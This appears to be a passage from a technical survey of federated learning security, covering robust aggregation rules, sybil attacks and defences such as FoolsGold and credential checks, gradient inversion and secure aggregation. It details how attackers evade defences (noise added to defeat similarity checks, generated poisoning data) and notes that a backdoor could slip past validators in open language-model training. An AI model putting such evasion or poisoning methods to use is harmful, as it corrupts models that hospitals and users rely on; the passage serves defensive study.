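Most of these guarantees assume that every client takes part in every round. If the server samples clients, a round can include too many attackers even when their share of the population is safe. If 20% of a large population of phones are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten are malicious in 3.3% of rounds. In 12% of rounds, at least four are malicious, which is more than a trimmed mean with f = 3 can tolerate. With 100 phones per round, the chance that at least half are malicious is below one in a billion.

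Rounds with more clients protect better against attackers but make it harder for an honest minority to influence the result. If 30% of honest clients send 1 and the rest send 0, those sending 1 are the majority in 8% of rounds of 11 clients, which makes the median 1. This almost never happens in rounds of 101 clients. Centred clipping is less sensitive to an unlucky round because a single step cannot move the result by more than S, even if every client is malicious.

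Local training adds a further difficulty because most of the proofs assume that each client sends one gradient, or its momentum, per round. Suppose half the honest clients have one of the two losses from the earlier example and half have the other, with η = 0.1. At the optimum, the variance of their updates is about 24 times as large after ten local steps as after one, which makes malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. But the model also moves further towards its resting point in each round, which offsets much of the attackers' advantage. For small κ, attackers can hold the model about 1.5√κ away from its resting point with one local step and about 1.9√κ away with ten. In this example, the extra steps have a larger effect through client drift, which shifts the resting point itself.

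### Two newer rules

Wang and colleagues' truncated-quadratic rule addresses a weakness of centred clipping. In the example with five updates, centred clipping settled at 1.175 because the attacker's update kept influencing the estimate. The new rule gives no weight to any update further than S from the current estimate. With the same starting point and radius, it settles at 1.05, the exact honest average. But it also gives no weight to honest outliers. In the hospital example, starting from 0 with S = 0.5, it ignores the three hospitals that send 1.

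The tests used six kinds of attack, and each rule's score was its lowest accuracy across them. On MNIST, with half the data sorted by label and 6 of 20 clients malicious, the new rule scored 93.4%, the coordinate-wise median 86.8% and the trimmed mean 75.4%. The geometric median and a rule equivalent to centred clipping scored about 10%, the same as random guessing. On CIFAR-10, with 4 of 25 clients malicious, the new rule scored 68.2% and the next best, the geometric median, scored 53.3%. The new rule also worked well on MNIST when the server set f to the largest possible value instead of the true one.

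The choice of attacks probably helped the new rule. Wang and colleagues enlarged one attack so that the malicious updates were longer than honest ones, and the new rule can reject such updates. Against small hidden shifts on MNIST, the new rule reached 93.4%, slightly less than the 95.1% of the rule equivalent to centred clipping. Their theory gives both rules the same κ, so it does not explain why the new rule did so much better against large updates.

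SpectralKrum, by Tripathi and colleagues, adapts Krum to non-IID data. It applies Krum only along the main directions of past averages, then discards any update with too large a component in other directions. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round. The results below are accuracies with two attackers, averaged over all rounds, so slow learning lowers them too.

| Rule | No attack | False labels | Attack designed to evade spectral filters |
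|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 45.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.7 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 |

SpectralKrum did much better than Krum, but Multi-Krum did better still in all three columns, simply by averaging several updates instead of choosing one. SpectralKrum also took about 1.3 seconds per round to combine the updates, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum. The comparison does not include the plain average, so it cannot show how much any of these defences reduce accuracy when nobody attacks.

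### Who bears the cost among a few hospitals

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured that cost in three medical federations. One predicts heart disease at four hospitals, one predicts breast cancer survival in six regions, and one classifies skin lesions from six centres. Malkani made each member of a federation the attacker in turn.

In a group of four hospitals with one attacker, Krum and Bulyan have too few clients to work. Bulyan needs at least seven clients to withstand one attacker. The trimmed mean is the same as the median in this case. If two of the four hospitals are attackers, no rule has a guarantee.

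Weighting by data size creates another problem, because one of the six skin centres holds 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median is the value at which the cumulative weight passes one half, so it always comes from this centre. The centre therefore determines the model even when everyone is honest, and the other five gain practically nothing from taking part. It would also have complete control of the model if it turned malicious.

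The unweighted medians, trimmed mean and centred clipping gave the least influence to the members whose updates were furthest from the rest. In the heart federation, that was the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. The unweighted median gave it about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin federation, it was the largest centre, whose influence also fell to about half of its share. In the breast cancer federation, Krum often chose the update from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients. With no attacker present, Krum scored 13 points below plain averaging in that federation.

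Malkani also trained every model without the attacking member, to separate the effect of an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. The table shows the results for the skin federation when the largest centre attacks. The first column is balanced accuracy in per cent, and the next two are changes in percentage points.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Change from losing its data | Further change from its attack | Under attack |
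|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 49.6 | −10.6 | −8.5 | 30.5 |
| Plain average, data weights | 54.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 | 21.3 |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 | 33.0 |
| Median, data weights | 48.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 | 12.4 |
| Trimmed mean, equal weights | 46.5 | −9.1 | −2.3 | 35.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 | 36.1 |
| Centred clipping, data weights | 54.6 | −15.6 | −16.1 | 22.9 |

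Most of the drop in accuracy with the equally weighted robust rules came from losing more than half of the honest data, which no aggregation rule can replace. When everyone was honest, centred clipping with equal weights was almost as accurate as an equally weighted average, but 5.4 points less accurate than ordinary FedAvg, which weights by data size. Under attack, it was 15 points more accurate than FedAvg. The choice between the two depends on how likely the largest centre is to fail.

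In the heart federation, the robust rules with equal weights barely helped. Averaged over attackers and attacks, accuracy was between 64.1% and 65.0% with these rules and 64.3% with the plain average. One attack, which kept its updates within the spread of the honest ones, left the worst-served hospital's accuracy almost unchanged under the plain average but cut it by 9.5 points under the median. All the models were linear, and some of the test sets were very small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger networks.

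## Sybil attacks: one adversary with many identities

Every robust rule in the last section works only if honest clients outnumber malicious ones. Hospitals that know one another can check this by counting the participants, but a federation that anyone can join can count only accounts, and several may belong to the same participant. If accounts are easy to create, one adversary can register enough sybils to form a majority.

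### Why identities are hard to check

In a peer-to-peer network, computers deal directly with strangers. There are three ways to learn whether two accounts belong to different parties: ask a trusted authority, test the accounts, or rely on other accounts to vouch for them. Douceur proved in 2002 that, for these networks, testing and vouching are not enough without a trusted authority.

A test has to be a task that one party could not complete for both accounts. Douceur's main example is a puzzle. The tester sends out a random number, and the account holder must find extra digits that make a hash function (which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length) return a string ending in a set number of zeros. Finding the digits takes many attempts, and checking them takes one. Such tests have four limits:

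- The puzzle must be easy enough for the slowest honest client, so an attacker with 1,000 times that client's computing power can pass as 1,000 clients.
- All clients must solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise one computer can solve them one after another and gain any number of identities.
- If q accepted clients can vouch for a new one, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as it likes.
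- Clients that vouch for others must also test at the same time. If 1,000 honest clients test newcomers at different times and q = 10, a single ordinary computer can obtain 100 identities.

Phones fit these conditions badly because they differ greatly in speed and come online at different hours. Federated learning has a central server that could act as the authority, but someone would still have to establish who is behind each account. A server that trains on anonymous phones does not have that information.

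### What extra identities gain under FedAvg

FedAvg gives an adversary two ways to gain weight: adding clients and overstating their data. Suppose that f of the n clients in a round are sybils and that each claims c times as much data as an honest client. Their share of the average is

cf / (n − f + cf)

If ten honest clients and five sybils all claim the same amount of data, the sybils have a third of the weight in the average. If each sybil claims ten times as much as an honest client, they have 83%. Capping the claims doesn't limit the number of sybils, and 90 sybils with ordinary claims would have 90% of the weight alongside the same ten honest clients.

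Extra identities also help an attacker when the server samples clients. If the server picks 100 clients per round from 1,000 honest clients and one attacker, the attacker takes part about once every ten rounds. If the attacker registers 1,000 sybils, about 50 of them take part in each round.

Clipping limits the size of each update but not the number of updates an attacker can send. In the earlier example, nine honest clients each sent +0.1 and one attacker's update was clipped to −0.2, so the average was +0.07. If that attacker adds 90 more identities and each sends −0.2, the average becomes about −0.17 and the model moves the wrong way.

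### Two sybils among twelve clients

When clients' data differ, an adversary may need very few sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh gave ten honest clients one MNIST digit each and trained a simple classifier for 3,000 rounds, with one local step per round. They then added sybils that held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
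|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5 | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0 | 35.9 | 96.2 |

The two sybils were only a sixth of the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that had any 1s. On non-IID data, an adversary needs to outweigh only the clients whose data contradict the false labels, so having more honest clients with other digits would not have helped much.

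In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the version published in 2020, Fung and colleagues repeated the attack with up to nine sybils. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which are robust rules, all failed as the number of sybils grew. Multi-Krum was given the exact number of sybils in advance but did especially badly, because it discarded honest updates, which differed more from one another than the sybils' updates did.

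The same paper describes an attack that prolongs training. Many servers stop training when the error no longer improves. Five sybils among 15 clients could keep disturbing the model so that training never stopped, or stopped only when they chose. This wastes the batteries and bandwidth of every honest client, even if the final model is good.

### Why updates alone cannot settle the matter

A server cannot always tell which of two groups of clients is honest, and extra identities make this problem worse. If ten clients send 0 and ten send 1, either group could be the honest one, so any answer is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

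A larger sybil majority is no easier to defend against. With 10 honest clients and 15 sybils, 10 of the sybils can behave exactly as 10 honest clients with different data would, and the other five can send anything. Earlier rounds do not help either, because the two groups of 10 could have swapped roles from the beginning. Therefore, no rule that uses only the updates can be safe against every sybil majority.

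An aggregation rule can still stop particular attacks by a majority if it also assumes something about how sybils behave, such as that they resemble one another. The protection lasts only as long as the adversary's sybils behave that way.

### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on that assumption. Sybils that share a goal should keep pushing the model in the same direction, while honest clients with different data push in different directions. The server gives less weight to clients that are too much alike:

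1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent, Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ. A single update is noisy because of the random batches, but the noise partly cancels in the sum.
2. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ)/(‖Hᵢ‖‖Hⱼ‖), which is 1 for histories in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Rescaling an update does not change it. The server can limit the comparison to the parameters that most affect the model's predictions.
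3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ. An honest client may resemble a sybil by accident, so whenever vⱼ > vᵢ, the server multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. Fung and colleagues call this step pardoning.
4. It gives each client the weight zᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ, using the reduced similarities, and divides all the weights by the largest one.
5. It replaces zᵢ with ln(zᵢ/(1 − zᵢ)) + 0.5 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This logit function pushes most weights to one end or the other.

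The server then adds Σᵢ zᵢΔᵢ to the model. The clients' claims about their data play no part.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. One honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to both sybils, and a second has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone. Without pardoning, the first honest client would get a weight of 0.28. Pardoning reduces its similarity to the sybils from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6/0.95 = 0.38, which raises its final weight to 1. The second honest client also gets 1, and both sybils get 0.

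In the most extreme test, 990 sybils joined ten honest clients and labelled 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept the model accurate. Without the logit function the attack succeeded, because the small weights of so many sybils added up. With five sybils, Fung and colleagues tried every pair of digits, and the attack never succeeded on more than about 2% of the targeted images. In most of these tests they compared only the current round's updates, without the histories. A separate test showed that the histories help when the sybils' updates are noisy.

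FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, because there is no second attacker sending similar updates. In one test on network traffic, it also penalised an honest client that seemed to be colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with a robust aggregation rule. When they added Multi-Krum with f = 1, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils attacking at the same time.

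Sybils can also make themselves look different. If two of them want to send the same update a, they can pick a random vector ζ and send a + ζ and a − ζ. The sum is still 2a, but if ζ is perpendicular to a, their similarity is only

(‖a‖² − ‖ζ‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖ζ‖²)

which is zero when the two vectors have the same length. This attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most important 10% or fewer, because the sybils had hidden their differences in parameters for the blank edges of the images. But when the server used only about 1%, honest clients also began to look alike and accuracy suffered.

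A more patient adversary can measure how similar its own sybils are and send false updates only when the similarity is below a set limit. With a very strict limit of 0.01, it would need at least ten sybils for each honest client that opposes it. This makes the attack harder, but it remains feasible because identities are easy to create. Sybils can also leave and rejoin under new names to clear their histories, so FoolsGold needs to recognise clients from one round to the next. It also needs to see each client's update.

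### A test with hospital records

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared FoolsGold and several robust rules with a check on who may take part. They used MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, to predict which patients died in hospital. The data covered 546,028 admissions, of which 2.16% ended in death. They divided the admissions among ten simulated hospitals using a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5, which gave death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%.

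The first comparison was without attackers. The network had 4,225 parameters, and the figures are averages over five runs, each with a new split.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| All records in one place | 0.876 |
| Federated, 100 rounds | 0.869 |
| Each hospital alone | 0.852 |

The difference between federated and central training was smaller than the variation between runs. On their own patients, the hospitals gained 0.017 on average from joining, and in the split the paper describes in detail, those with very few deaths gained 0.05 to 0.08. This matches the Brazilian study, in which hospitals with little data gained the most. Federated training also ran too long. When Tertulino and colleagues used held-out data to choose the best round, it was always one of the first five, and the AUC rose to 0.889.

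These scores are weak evidence of performance in clinical use, because the inputs include the numbers of diagnoses and procedures in the whole stay, which are complete only at discharge. The ten hospitals are also subsets of one hospital system's records, so they share its coding practices.

Each attack added 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils to the ten hospitals in round 10, so that sybils made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the clients. In the simplest attack, they all sent the same random vector. Under plain averaging, the AUC fell to 0.826 with two sybils and 0.568 with five. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum withstood five sybils but failed with ten. Tertulino and colleagues had configured these rules with the true number of sybils, so the rules might do worse in practice.

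The table gives the AUC when half the clients were sybils. In the second attack, each sybil added its own noise to the common vector. In the third, the sybils trained normally on real records with the outcomes reversed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC near 0 means the model ranks patients almost exactly backwards.

| Defence | Identical random updates | Varied random updates | False labels |
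|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | failed | 0.89 |

FoolsGold gave no weight to sybils that sent identical updates and kept an AUC of about 0.89 even when they were 60% of the clients. When the sybils added noise to vary their updates, the AUC fell to 0.46 with only five sybils. The noise reduced the similarity between the sybils' updates to 0.5. The honest hospitals' updates were more alike than that because the hospitals were all learning to predict the same outcome. FoolsGold therefore took weight away from the hospitals, and the sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26.

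Krum picks the tightest group of updates, so identical sybils defeat it but very different ones do not. FoolsGold has the opposite weakness. With ten sybils and less noise, both defences withstood the attack, but the median still failed. An adversary that knows which defence the server uses can choose the amount of noise accordingly.

The random vectors were much longer than honest updates, so clipping each update to the median length in the round stopped them when sybils made up no more than half of the clients. Clipping did not stop sybils with false labels, whose updates were about as long as the hospitals'. With ten of these sybils, the AUC was 0.20. False labels are the more realistic attack, and FoolsGold defended well against them, but the study did not test sybils that combined false labels with noise.

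### Checking credentials before accepting updates

Tertulino and colleagues propose an alternative that does not depend on what the sybils send. A licensing board or health ministry checks each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for the hospital's cryptographic key. The credential has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it.

In every round, a hospital trains its model and records a hash of it in a registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls. The registry accepts entries only from keys with valid credentials. The hospital sends the model itself to the server, which ignores any model that doesn't match a recorded hash.

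The registry rejected all 15,785 entries that sybils attempted during training. With plain averaging, the AUC was 0.873 at every share of sybils, compared with 0.874 without an attack. This follows from the design, since updates that the server never uses cannot change the model. The experiment confirms that the software works, but security depends on an honest issuer and an honest server. The adversary now has to deceive or corrupt the issuer to create a sybil.

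The check does not protect against a real hospital that turns malicious. When the largest hospital reversed its labels, the average AUC over three runs fell from 0.872 to 0.746, mainly because one run fell to 0.480. When the two largest reversed theirs, the average was 0.411. Plain averaging made this worse by giving the largest hospitals the most weight.

Combining the check with the median solved both problems in these tests. The AUC was 0.893 with up to 15 sybils, 0.894 with one malicious hospital and 0.893 with two. The credential check kept honest hospitals in the majority, which was enough for the median to work. Tertulino and colleagues did not test backdoors, more than two malicious hospitals or hospitals that lie about their data size.

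The median was slightly more accurate than plain averaging here, mostly because its accuracy declined less in later rounds. This may not be true for real hospitals whose patients differ more, as in Malkani's skin-lesion federation.

The blockchain is optional if the hospitals trust whoever runs the server, because ordinary digital certificates would then exclude sybils equally well at almost no cost. The blockchain mainly lets every member see which updates the registry accepted. On a local test network, it added about 1% to the training time. A round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum blockchain at the study's assumed prices, compared with $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

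### Other ways to establish trust

Licensing works for hospitals because a public authority already knows them. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, ensuring that each party gets only one certificate usually takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and slow for a large system. The issuer must also find and revoke stolen identities. Open federations have looked for cheaper substitutes.

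**Clean data at the server.** Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on a small dataset of its own in each round. If its update is Δ₀, a client's trust score is

max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

where cos is the cosine similarity. Updates that point away from the server's get a score of zero. The server rescales the others to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by their scores. With fewer than 100 clean examples, a digit classifier had a test error of 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and had designed their attack for this rule. FedAvg had the same error without an attack.

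FLTrust lets anyone take part anonymously, but more sybils still give an adversary more influence. Suppose that the server's update is (1, 0) and that ten honest clients each have a score of 0.8 and send updates that average (0.8, 0). A hundred sybils could each send (0.2, 0.98) and get a score of 0.2. Their total weight would be 20, against 8 for the honest clients, and the weighted average would be (0.37, 0.70). The model would still move in the server's direction, but it would move almost twice as far in a perpendicular direction that the sybils chose.

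The clean data must also resemble the clients' data overall. Tertulino and colleagues object that a server for hospitals would need representative patient records, which the federation exists to avoid collecting. Cruder uses of clean data can also exclude honest clients. Fung and colleagues tested each client's update on 10,000 clean digit images and rejected any that lowered accuracy. When each client had images of only one digit, this rejected nine of the ten honest clients, because learning one digit makes a model worse at the others.

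**Proof of a real device.** A manufacturer can build a secret key into each phone, and the server can accept only one update per key. Fung and colleagues mention this check and CAPTCHAs, which test whether a user is human, but assume that the adversary can get around both. Douceur pointed out that hardware keys still depend on an authority, the manufacturer.

At $25 per phone, the price Shejwalkar and colleagues used, 10,000 sybils would cost $250,000. People with older or modified phones may be unable to join, and a fixed key would let the server track a phone across rounds. Secure hardware can also prove that a client runs the right program, but Fung and colleagues note that the program may still train on false data.

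**Anonymous credentials.** A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof can include a tag that stays the same for a given credential within a round, which prevents a client from taking part twice. Tags from different rounds cannot be linked to the same client. Tertulino and colleagues released code for such proofs but did not evaluate it, and its tags are not yet tied to the training rounds.

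If anonymity prevents the server from recognising clients from one round to the next, the server cannot keep FoolsGold's histories or correct for uneven participation. It also becomes harder to find and expel a client that keeps sending bad updates.

**Proof of work.** A system can let any client join but require it to spend computing time in every round. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, by Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, proposes such a system, called SyDeLP, in which clients solve puzzles. A computer has to carry out the steps of each puzzle one after another, so extra processors cannot solve a single puzzle faster. Each puzzle also depends on the client's key and the latest entry in a shared ledger, so clients cannot reuse solutions or prepare them in advance.

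Constant puzzles would burden honest clients, so SyDeLP reduces the work for those whose updates a robust rule keeps accepting. Over R rounds, a client with a score of j does

D · ((R − a)/(R − 1))ʲ

where D is the initial amount of work and a is a security setting. The score rises by one when the rule accepts an update and falls by one when it does not. With R = 100 and a = 2, a client with a perfect record does 37% of the initial work in the last round.

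An adversary could behave well at first to earn the same discount, then use the saved effort to add sybils. If it can solve P full puzzles per round, the formula limits it to aP identities, or 40 if P = 20 and a = 2. The server can set its robust rule to tolerate that many. But the guarantee requires a reliable estimate of the adversary's computing power, and Douceur's objection still applies if the adversary has much more than expected.

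**Proof of stake.** The server can also weight clients by the money they deposit. An adversary then gains nothing by dividing one deposit among 100 identities. However, a rich adversary can buy influence, and honest clients with little money have little influence, even if their data are good. The deposit also deters misbehavior only if someone can prove that a client misbehaved, which is difficult when an unusual update may come from unusual patients.

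The table summarises what each method requires.

| Basis of trust | What another identity costs | Who can join | What clients give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional credential | deceiving or corrupting the issuer | approved institutions | anonymity |
| Device key | another real device | owners of approved devices | being untraceable, unless a proof hides the key |
| Anonymous credential | another real credential | anyone the issuer approves | little |
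| Clean data at the server | almost nothing | anyone | nothing |
| Proof of work | computing time | anyone with a fast enough computer | time and energy |
| Stake | money | anyone who can pay | a deposit |

Clean data on the server is the only defence that keeps a federation fully open and anonymous without burdening the clients, but it works only where the server can obtain representative examples. Credentials suit a federation of a few hospitals because the members already know one another. Phones are harder because a strong identity check conflicts with the aim of knowing as little as possible about each user.

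### Fake clients with generated data

A fake client does not need a real user or real data. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe an attack in which each malicious client creates several sybils and generates training data for them. In the standard set-up, 20 of 50 clients are malicious and each adds five sybils, which raises the attacker's share of the clients from 40% to 80%.

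The attacker first trains a target model, w′, that classifies 1s as 7s. It then takes real images of 7s and alters them until their gradient at the current global model, wₜ, points in the direction of wₜ − w′. Since training moves against the gradient, a sybil that trains on these images moves its model towards w′. The images keep their correct label, 7, and the sybils can run the ordinary training software. The attacker needs to alter only 32 images per malicious client.

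Zhu and colleagues report that their attack outperformed others in simulations. But the server used plain averaging, which cannot withstand an 80% majority of any kind, so these results do not show that the attack could defeat a defence. The attack's main advantage is that the malicious clients do not have to share their real data with the sybils.

*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) points out that differential privacy can make fake clients harder for existing defences to detect. A dishonest server can also create fake clients to isolate an honest client's update.

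### Defences without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network, and no server sees all the updates. An adversary can exploit this by connecting each honest client to only one sybil. The client then has no second sybil to compare the first with, so FoolsGold's test fails.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) presents SybilWall, a defence against sybil attacks. Clients pass on signed records of other clients' past models, favouring records from nearby clients. Each client can then compare its neighbours with clients further away and reduce the weight of any that look too similar. It always gives its own model full weight.

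In tests with 99 honest clients, only SybilWall was among the best methods in every scenario. It kept label-flipping attacks under control whether honest clients had an average of one sybil neighbour or four. It only delayed backdoor attacks, whose success rate kept rising during training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once ordinary accuracy has levelled off, before the backdoor takes full effect.

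Attacks on SybilWall became less successful as sybils were added, because there were more models resembling one another for it to detect. An adversary therefore does better with fewer sybils, and SybilWall cannot stop a lone attacker. SybilWall also assumes that the adversary lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each sybil, but an operator of many real phones would have that power.

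Mosqueda González and colleagues compared SybilWall with SyDeLP on a set of spam messages, with 33 malicious clients out of 100. SyDeLP did well against more of the attacks, while SybilWall did not effectively counter poisoning. When sybils trained separate models on reversed labels, every defence failed, with F1-scores close to zero. The researchers fixed the number of malicious clients in advance and left out the blockchain, so they tested SyDeLP's robust rule, Multi-Krum, but not whether its puzzles would keep sybils out.

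### Open training of language models

Some projects have trained large language models over the internet on computers whose owners they did not vet, relying mainly on checking the work. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors generated answers for training with the current version of the model, and a method called TOPLOC verified that they had used that version.

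Also in 2025, Gauntlet, a scoring system on the Bittensor blockchain, accepted training updates from anyone for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its validators measured the model's loss before and after applying an update, kept a running rating of each contributor and checked that contributors had not copied one another's work. The same approach helped train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, in 2026.

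These checks make sybils less of a concern. An adversary that copies one update under ten names should fail the test for separate work, and one that does ten contributors' worth of useful training does no harm. A subtle backdoor could still pass, because an update can lower the loss on ordinary text and also change the model's behaviour on a rare trigger. The validators can test contributions this way because the project supplies the training text. By contrast, the server in a federation of hospitals cannot repeat a hospital's training, because the patient records stay at the hospital.

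## What updates reveal, and how secure aggregation and noise hide it

A hospital's records stay at the hospital, but the server can sometimes work out what they contain from the hospital's updates. Two techniques limit this. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy adds random noise to the result.

### Reading words from a gradient

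Suppose that a keyboard model predicts whether a message will end with an emoji. It counts how often each word occurs, ignoring the order (a "bag of words"), multiplies each count xⱼ by a weight, and turns the total into a probability p. With the usual loss for such a model, the gradient entry for word j is

(p − y) · xⱼ

where y is 1 if the message ended with an emoji and 0 if it did not. Take the message "late again, sorry, so late", which has no emoji, and suppose that p = 0.3. The gradient is 0.6 for "late", 0.3 for "again", "sorry" and "so", and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Anyone who sees the gradient can list the words in the message and tell that "late" occurs twice as often as the others.

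More local training does not hide the words. Each step changes only the weights of words in the current batch, so after an epoch the non-zero entries in the update show the client's whole vocabulary. Models that read words in order can have the same weakness, because they store separate parameters for each word. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that a server can sometimes use a user's latest update to learn individual words that user has typed.

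### Reconstructing whole examples

Images can leak in a similar way. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, the gradient is g·x for the weights and g for b. Dividing the first by the second gives the exact image. With several images in the batch, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them.

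Most image networks start with a different kind of layer, so an attacker has to search for the image instead. The attacker starts with random pixels x, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to minimise

D(∇ℓ(w; x), ∇ℓ(w; x*)) + a penalty for unnatural images

where x* is the client's real image, whose gradient the attacker has seen, and D measures the distance between the two gradients. This is called gradient inversion.

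Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived a limit on the reconstruction error. One term in this limit is proportional to the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch, so it grows eightfold when the batch goes from 1 image to 64, and sevenfold when the images go from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224. The proof assumes that the search problem is bowl-shaped, which is unrealistic for neural networks, but reconstructions in the experiments also got worse with larger batches and images. Deeper networks, better-trained models and batches with repeated labels made the attack harder too.

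Local steps hinder gradient inversion because the server sees only the total change after many steps, each starting from different weights. To match that change, the server has to simulate the client's training. Guo and colleagues tested this on small photographs, with one local epoch and batches of 16. The structural similarity between the reconstructed and original images, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.51 when the server knew the client's training settings and 0.15 when it treated the whole update as a single gradient. The higher score is more relevant because the server usually chooses the step size, batch size and number of epochs. They conclude that FedAvg itself resists the attack.

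An attack can produce a realistic picture without a leak. Some attacks use a generator, a network trained to produce images of a given kind. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, one such attack still produced plausible images as long as it was given the label, because the generator had supplied most of the picture.

### How serious the threat is

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker favourable conditions, with one image per batch, one local step and full knowledge of the label. They attacked five modern image classifiers at their normal resolution, and only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable reconstruction, with a similarity of 0.39. Adding a second image to the batch reduced the similarity to 0.11. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients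 trained them in the usual way.

Valadi and colleagues' conclusion that reconstruction is improbable applies to modern image models and a server that follows the protocol. They tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers with a generator or similar prior knowledge. An older design, a version of ResNet-18, leaked images even in batches of 16. They warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the models they found vulnerable. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in the result.

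*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended gradient inversion attacks to language models, large batches and information accumulated over several rounds. A modern image classifier's resistance to inversion is weak evidence that a keyboard model is safe, because the keyboard model's update may list the user's words.

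A malicious server can learn much more from updates by changing the model it sends out. For example, it can choose weights so that only one example in the batch affects a certain unit, which makes the division described above exact again. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes. However, a client can detect them only if its software checks for them, and on a phone that software may come from the company that runs the server.

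### How data-protection authorities treat updates

The risk of a leak can raise legal concerns before any attack succeeds. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information, which another participant could extract. The providers did not extend the project. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the specific risks.

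Under the 2025 *TechDispatch* by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data-protection authority, the controller (the organisation legally responsible for the data) must assess in each case whether someone could extract information about an individual from the updates. According to the paper, reconstruction will probably be impossible in most cases and work for only a fraction of the data in others. If it is possible, the controller must have suitable safeguards. The finished model needs a separate assessment.

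The paper describes the technology and is not a formal policy position of the Supervisor. It lists secure aggregation, differential privacy and trusted hardware as possible safeguards but warns that none is sufficient in every case.

### Masks that cancel

FedAvg needs only the weighted sum of the updates and the total weight. Secure aggregation gives the server these two sums and hides the rest.

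In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 7. The mask is 10 for clients 1 and 2, 4 for clients 1 and 3, and 6 for clients 2 and 3.

| Client | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +10 + 4 | 17 |
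| 2 | 5 | −10 + 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | −4 − 6 | −3 |

The server adds 17, 1 and −3 and gets 15, which is also 3 + 5 + 7. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so all three cancel.

Small masks would still reveal something about the size of each value. The real protocol therefore rounds updates to whole numbers and uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, −3 becomes 97, and the sum, 115, becomes 15. If each mask is equally likely to be any position on the clock, a masked value looks completely random.

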